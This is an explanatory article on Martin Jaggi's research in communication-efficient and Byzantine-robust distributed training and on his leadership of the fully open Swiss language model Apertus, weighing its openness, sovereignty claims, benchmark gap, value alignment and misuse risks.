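PowerSGD became part of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. But Agarwal, Wang and colleagues tested it and two other compression methods in more than 200 set-ups typical of data centres, and compression made training faster in only six (*On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems*, 2021). On 96 GPUs, one step of training the image network ResNet-101 took 262 milliseconds without compression and 470 with PowerSGD.

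Agarwal and colleagues' uncompressed baseline was hard to beat because it overlaps much of the communication with computation. Training computes the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last, so the machines can send the finished layers while they work on the others. Compression competes with this work for the same GPUs. For the smaller ResNet-50, compressing and unpacking with rank 4 took 45 milliseconds, more than a third of the 122 milliseconds needed to compute the gradient. The comparison also ignored any loss of accuracy from compression, which favoured compression.

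PowerSGD did speed up training of BERT, a larger language model, by about 19% with rank-4 compression on 96 GPUs. Compression can also help on slow networks. For ResNet-101 on 64 GPUs, the researchers' performance model predicts a benefit from rank-4 compression below 8.2 gigabits per second. In a simulation in *Is Network the Bottleneck of Distributed Training?* (2020), tenfold compression was enough for almost perfect scaling at 10 gigabits per second, but compression was much less useful at 100. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) still lists computing overhead and incompatibility with all-reduce among the main obstacles. Large compression ratios are therefore poor evidence of faster training, and the laboratory's methods are most useful where bandwidth is scarce.

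### Training without a central server

Bandwidth is often scarce when the machines are far apart or belong to different owners. A central server then becomes a bottleneck because it has to exchange messages with every machine. Decentralized training avoids this by having each machine communicate only with its neighbours. On a ring, for example, each machine has only two neighbours, however many machines take part.

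The machines can agree on a common model by gossip, which means that each one repeatedly moves its model towards those of its neighbours. Compressing the models before sending them disrupts this. The compression error stays large even when the models almost agree, so they never settle on the exact average. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, solved this problem by compressing differences. In their method, Choco-SGD, every machine has a public copy of its model, which its neighbours also store. Each step has four parts:

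1. The machine takes an SGD step on its own data.
2. It compresses the difference between its model and its public copy, and sends the result to its neighbours.
3. The machine and its neighbours add this message to their versions of the public copy, so that these remain identical.
4. The machine moves its model a short way towards its neighbours' public copies.

Whatever compression leaves out remains in the difference at the next step, so a later message can include it. As the public copies approach the models, the differences shrink, and so does the compression error.

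The leading term of the error bound is proportional to 1/(nT) for n machines and T steps, as it would be with a central server and no compression. The data may differ between machines, but the proof assumes that each machine's function is smooth and strongly convex, that the stochastic gradients have bounded average size, and that the network is fixed and connected. The higher-order terms can be very large. On a ring, the largest term that shrinks like 1/T² grows with the eighth power of n, so doubling the number of machines multiplies it by up to 256.

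The main experiment was much smaller: nine machines on a ring trained a logistic regression. The researchers made the task difficult by giving almost every machine examples of only one class. Choco-SGD did nearly as well as the uncompressed method while sending a hundredth of the data. In a separate test of averaging alone, sending 1% of the entries took about 100 times as many rounds, so it saved little or nothing overall. Training can save data because gradient noise, not disagreement between the machines, limits progress in the long run. Koloskova and colleagues measured steps and transmitted bits, not running time.

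### Faulty and malicious participants

Averaging also lets one machine ruin the result by sending a huge wrong gradient. Researchers call such machines Byzantine, whether they are malicious or broken. A common defence replaces the average with something like a median. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that this can fail even when no machine is malicious or broken. If an odd number of machines each report +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0 but the median is always +1 or −1. In a test on handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class and a quarter to another, models trained with several such rules learned only these two classes.

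Attackers can also hide small errors within the normal noise of the gradients and repeat them at every step. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that no method without a memory of who sent what can fully overcome this. In their solution, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, which reduces the noise from honest workers and makes a persistent bias visible. The server limits how far any one message can move the result away from a central estimate.

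The guarantee assumes that all workers use the same kind of data and that the set of faulty workers never changes. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes momentum as the leading approach but points out that the second assumption matters, because a faulty worker's old errors still affect its running average after the worker recovers.

### The turn to language models

A language model was one of the test cases for PowerSGD in 2019. Language models have since become a main subject of Jaggi's research. In ML Anthology's list of Jaggi's papers, they appear in none of the seven titles from 2019 and five of the twelve from 2025.

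LLMs normally compare each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. In *Landmark Attention* (2023), Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Jaggi worked on random access, which means going directly to the relevant earlier passages.

Other papers are closer to the laboratory's original focus on optimization. LLM training usually lowers the step size, or learning rate, along a curve that ends at a planned final step, so comparing several training lengths requires training a new model for each. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), by Alexander Hägele, Atli Kosson, Jaggi and three co-authors, examines the alternative of keeping the learning rate constant and lowering it only in a final cooldown. A single long run can then branch into cooldowns at several points, each of which gives a finished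 model. Hägele, Kosson and Jaggi studied the cooldown further in a 2025 paper with Aleksandr Dremov.

Two papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, continue this work on efficient training. Kosson, Jaggi and three co-authors studied how to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which avoids expensive trial runs. A popular method for this, µP, adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to the model's size. Weight decay, a routine part of training, shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The paper's title states its conclusion, *Weight Decay May Matter More than µP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*.

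The other paper, *Beyond URLs*, by Dongyang Fan, Diba Hashemi, Karimireddy and Jaggi, concerns metadata, which is information about a training document, such as its web address. Fan, Vinko Sabolčec and Jaggi had reported in 2025 that web addresses help in training. *Beyond URLs* examines more kinds of metadata and where to place them, with the aim of making training more efficient.

Several of the people behind this research also built Apertus. Jaggi was one of three project leads, with Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, according to the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The core team included Hägele, and also Bettina Messmer and Sabolčec, who wrote with Jaggi on selecting multilingual training text. Two other core members, Alejandro Hernández-Cano and Dhia Garbaya, worked with Schlag and Jaggi on training LLMs with 8-bit numbers,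 which use less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. The laboratory's research probably influenced how the team trained Apertus, but the overlap in people doesn't show which of the laboratory's techniques they used.

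## Apertus and Jaggi's case for open, sovereign AI models

In the Swiss AI Initiative, Jaggi is a voting member of the Steering Committee and co-leads Apertus with Antoine Bosselut and Imanol Schlag. He has argued in interviews for AI models that anyone can inspect and run.

### How the Initiative makes decisions

The Steering Committee of the Swiss AI Initiative sets strategy, shapes research areas and allocates resources, according to the Initiative's *Organization* page. EPFL and ETH Zurich have equal voting power. Jaggi, Bosselut and Pascal Frossard vote for EPFL, and Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra vote for ETH Zurich. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which runs the Alps supercomputer, has an observer. According to an older Initiative page, the committee also appoints the scientific leads of each research area. That page lists Jaggi, Bosselut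 and Schlag as the leads for "Advanced LLMs".

The main resource is computing time. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the Initiative received ten million GPU hours a year on Alps. Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people disagree about the allocation. Jaggi and Bosselut have a potential conflict of interest because they hold two of the six votes on the committee that decides the allocation.

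The Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) has no seat on the committee and seems to deal mainly with partners and users. Schlag's 2026 slides for CH Open, a Swiss open-source association, list three ways for companies to take part: a free circle for small and medium-sized firms, SNAI membership with access to expertise and events, and multi-year research partnerships. SNAI is also listed in the Apertus use policy as the provider of a filter for personal data.

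### Three degrees of openness

AI developers can release a model in three main ways:

| Type | Weights | Training code and data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Withheld | Withheld | GPT, Claude |
| Open-weight | Public | Wholly or partly withheld | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Fully open | Public | Public, or public instructions for reconstructing the data | Apertus, OLMo |

An organization that has the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, can run the model on its own computers instead of having to send its text to the developer or a company that hosts the model. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task. If the training data is also available, outsiders can check what the model learned from, such as whether the data includes a newspaper's articles or the questions of a test on which the model scored well. Jaggi and Swissinfo call this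 third type "open source".

### Apertus from launch to version 1.5

EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, intermediate versions from the training run, the training code and documentation of the data. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. In the launch announcement, Jaggi called the release a "blueprint" for trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive AI.

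The final training run took 6 million GPU hours, and Schlag estimated that experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million. Sanders and Schneier calculate that this would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices.

The team used only publicly available text and respected opt-outs in robots.txt, a file in which websites state what automated programs may collect. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, the team applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to text that others had collected earlier, even if the site had allowed copying at the time. This removed more than 2.5 million documents. The team also filtered out personal data and toxic content.

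These rules have limits. An opt-out system includes everyone who has not objected, and the team does not appear to plan to pay authors. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, promises to respect opt-outs only "where possible". The use policy warns that the data and the model may still contain personal information.

CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which extends the first model, on 24 July 2026. Jaggi explained in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it incorporates feedback from the first release and adds new abilities. The model now accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers, and handles up to 262,144 tokens (pieces of text) at once, four times as many as before. The team also introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware.

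On 17 September 2026, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, which has tens of millions of users. Developers of commercial chatbots learn a great deal from their users' reactions, which academic teams usually can't do. Anchisi (2026) explains in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that conversations in Lumo remain private, but users can choose to send anonymous feedback to the Apertus researchers. Jaggi said this would help the team see where to make the model more useful and robust.

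By late October, Apertus had passed six million downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since an organization can download a model many times or never use the copy it downloads. In September, Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions.

### Jaggi's argument

Jaggi gave his reasons for building Apertus in a 2026 interview with ti&m, a Swiss IT company, before the release of version 1.5. His argument has four premises:

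- Commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT are black boxes.
- Sensitive and public uses need a model that organizations can inspect and run themselves.
- Fully open models are only months behind open-weight ones and can catch up.
- Companies alone should not decide which values AI follows.

### Inspection

The first premise is largely right about how companies build their models. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can check the full training data of Claude or ChatGPT, while anyone with enough time and expertise can check whether Apertus follows its own data rules. Jaggi considers this a goal in its own right. "There are two benchmarks: performance and the trust people have in the model," he said in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*.

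But the published data and code do not show why a model with 70 billion parameters gives a particular answer, so in that sense Apertus is a black box too.

Outsiders also can't fully inspect how Apertus was trained. To align its answers on controversial issues with a set of published principles, the team used another model, Qwen3-32B, to score the answers, and then trained Apertus towards the high-scoring ones. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which does not disclose its training data.

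AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* graded the public summary of the model's training data C and C+. The grades don't refute the claim that Apertus is fully open, because they apply to the summary and not the data. But they do suggest that a reader who relies on the summary will learn less than the word "transparent" implies.

### Local control and sovereignty

The migration office of the canton of Ticino is an example of the need for local control. It handles personal documents in several languages, and the canton did not want to send them to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the Ticino company Artificialy therefore fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model for an in-house translation service. Jaggi also mentioned pilot projects at the Federal Supreme Court and in the City of Zurich.

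However, local control requires only open weights. Jaggi told ti&m that Apertus is no different from open-weight models in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. Ticino could run Qwen on its own servers, and its documents would be just as private. The case for Apertus over Qwen has to be that a public body should also know what data the model was trained on, or that Switzerland should be able to build the next version itself.

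Some institutions with confidential data don't insist on local control. Allen (2025) noted in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* that the bank UBS was already working with OpenAI and Microsoft.

Jaggi argues for sovereignty on the grounds that Apertus suits organizations that do not want to rely on American or Chinese providers. Bosselut goes further, telling Swissinfo that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or send users' data to the US government. A downloaded open-weight model avoids both risks, although its developer could still stop releasing new versions.

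If sovereign AI means AI that a country can run, inspect and change without depending on a foreign supplier, Apertus meets the definition as software. The hardware does not, because the Alps supercomputer contains nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips and Switzerland has no domestic replacement for them. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess makes the same distinction in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), arguing that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

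### The performance gap

Jaggi told ti&m that open-weight models, such as DeepSeek from China, were only a few months behind the leading commercial ones, and that fully open models were a few months behind the open-weight ones.

Apertus seems to have been much further behind. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimated that version 1.0 was around two years behind the best US models at its launch. If open-weight models were only months behind at the time, Apertus trailed them by most of those two years. Magnolfi's company sells services based on Apertus, so he has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

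Jaggi was speaking of fully open models in general, and Apertus was not the strongest of them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its larger version scored 69.6%, while GPT-5 scored above 92%. Sanders and Schneier put Apertus's score about 8% below that of OLMo 2, a fully open American model with fewer than half as many parameters. They compared Apertus with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. In the Apertus team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

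Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap somewhat. The Zurich digital agency Liip tested both versions in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports results for 20 questions, with answers scored from 1 to 6. Faithfulness measures how far the sources support each part of an answer.

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
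|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers (above 2) | 20 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Good answers (above 3) | 13 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The fall in acceptable answers may not be a step back, because version 1.5 more often declines to answer when it lacks information, and Liip's scale gives refusals the lowest score. But faithfulness, Liip's most important criterion, hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did better than version 1.5 on all three measures.

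Twenty questions are too few for firm conclusions, and a difference of two good answers could be chance. The software around the model also caused some errors. For example, the search system failed to find the latest figure for Zurich's population. Still, the results fit a gap of years better than one of months. Liip had not yet used Apertus in any client project.

Jaggi firmly believes that fully open models can continue to catch up, though he named the accelerating pace of the field as the main challenge and called for more international sharing of computing power. The data rules are another obstacle. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that full openness means giving up some data, which lowers performance. Commercial developers now pay for some of that material. Sanders and Schneier, who themselves advocate public AI, warn that the gap in data could widen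 if public projects don't do the same.

Jaggi told ti&m to expect a completely new base model towards the end of 2026. It would be a mixture of experts, which saves computation by using only part of the network for each piece of text. In September, Swissinfo reported a roadmap that puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027. If this is the same model, its release has slipped. Version 1.5, which Schlag had aimed to release in the spring, was also late. These delays are short, but they matter because, according to Magnolfi, the field advances every three months.

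### A foundation to adapt

Supporters of Apertus reply that critics who compare it with ChatGPT misunderstand its purpose. A month after the launch, Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* explained that the model is a base for others to adapt, not a finished product for the public. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, said in an interview reported by Swissinfo that many critics had misinterpreted the project's aim. Chatbots that other organizations built on the model had added to the confusion.

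Several projects have used Apertus in this way:

- Artificialy, which built Ticino's translation service, often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's national languages.
- AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project. Teo chose it because researchers can know exactly what data went into it.
- EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical LLMs.
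- The organization Current AI built a chatbot on it, as reported by Petersen, in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*.

These cases are good evidence that Apertus is useful, particularly for translation and for research that depends on known data, but not that it is the best base for most purposes. SEA-LION and MeditronFO also use other models, and developers can adapt open-weight models just as easily. The reply therefore answers the comparison with ChatGPT but not the one with Qwen or Llama.

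### Who decides the values

When ti&m asked about bias and misinformation, Jaggi said that aligning AI with human values remains a major problem and that individual companies should not settle it on their own. He argued that AI should reflect the views of broader parts of the population, which requires a public discussion. He hoped that Apertus could contribute to that discussion.

So far, researchers have made most of these decisions for Apertus. The principles that Qwen used to score Apertus's answers come from the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover topics such as privacy, sustainability and human agency. The Apertus team drafted the charter and then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, whose average agreement was 97%. High agreement is not surprising for principles this general, since few people oppose privacy. It is harder to decide what a model should do when privacy conflicts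 with another principle.

Sanders and Schneier also point out that the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions, because the scientists did not want to give up control. The Initiative has said it will set up a broader democratic process to revise the charter. Until then, the public has not chosen the values in Apertus, though the model does offer an alternative to those chosen by companies.

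Publishing the charter does let critics compare what the team intended with what the model does. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, from December 2025, journalists did something similar for gender and ethnic stereotypes. They asked Apertus to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, and it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. For a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. ChatGPT gave similar answers to related questions, although Apertus added warnings against stereotypes.

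The journalists wrote their own prompts and did not report how often each kind of answer appeared. Their test shows that Apertus can reproduce stereotypes, but not whether it does so more or less than other models. Bettina Messmer, one of Apertus's main developers, replied that the team had filtered the data before training but had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity in the first version.

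Anyone who fine-tunes Apertus can change its values, which lets different communities adapt the model to their own views but weakens the charter's influence. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang calls each adaptation a possible point of "ethical drift" and argues that governance has to continue after release.

### Misuse and wider risks

Nobody can recall a model's weights after an open release, a drawback that Jaggi's four premises leave out. A company that discovers criminals using its closed model can block their accounts or change the model for everyone. Once someone has downloaded Apertus, its developers can do neither. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, describes the dilemma for cybersecurity, where the same abilities can help defenders and attackers.

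The use policy offers limited protection. According to a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, people who download the model from Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, may have to accept the policy, but they can then pass on copies under the Apache licence alone, so the recipients need not agree to it. SNAI's personal-data filter is also optional.

When ti&m asked Jaggi what measures were in place to prevent abuse, such as users generating harmful content, he named none and spoke instead about hallucinations, values and the need for public debate. Later in the interview he mentioned a classifier that removes toxic content from the training data. This filtering affects every copy of the model, unlike a filter on a company's website, but it offers little protection against a user who fine-tunes the model on harmful material.

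The objection is less urgent for now because criminals can already download much stronger models than Apertus, so withholding it would achieve little. That defence will become less convincing if Apertus approaches the capability of the best open-weight models, as Jaggi hopes it will.

Jaggi does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI, how governments should regulate it or whether to pause its development. The team designed Apertus to comply with the EU AI Act, but that does not show what he thinks of the law. His closest remarks are in a May interview, Qorus' *Switzerland and AI* (2026). He called AI a revolution and said it had reached a superhuman level in areas such as mathematics and software engineering but still failed unexpectedly at problems that are easy for people. He recommended measuring these abilities and limitations carefully as models change,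 and finding practical ways for humans to oversee the models.
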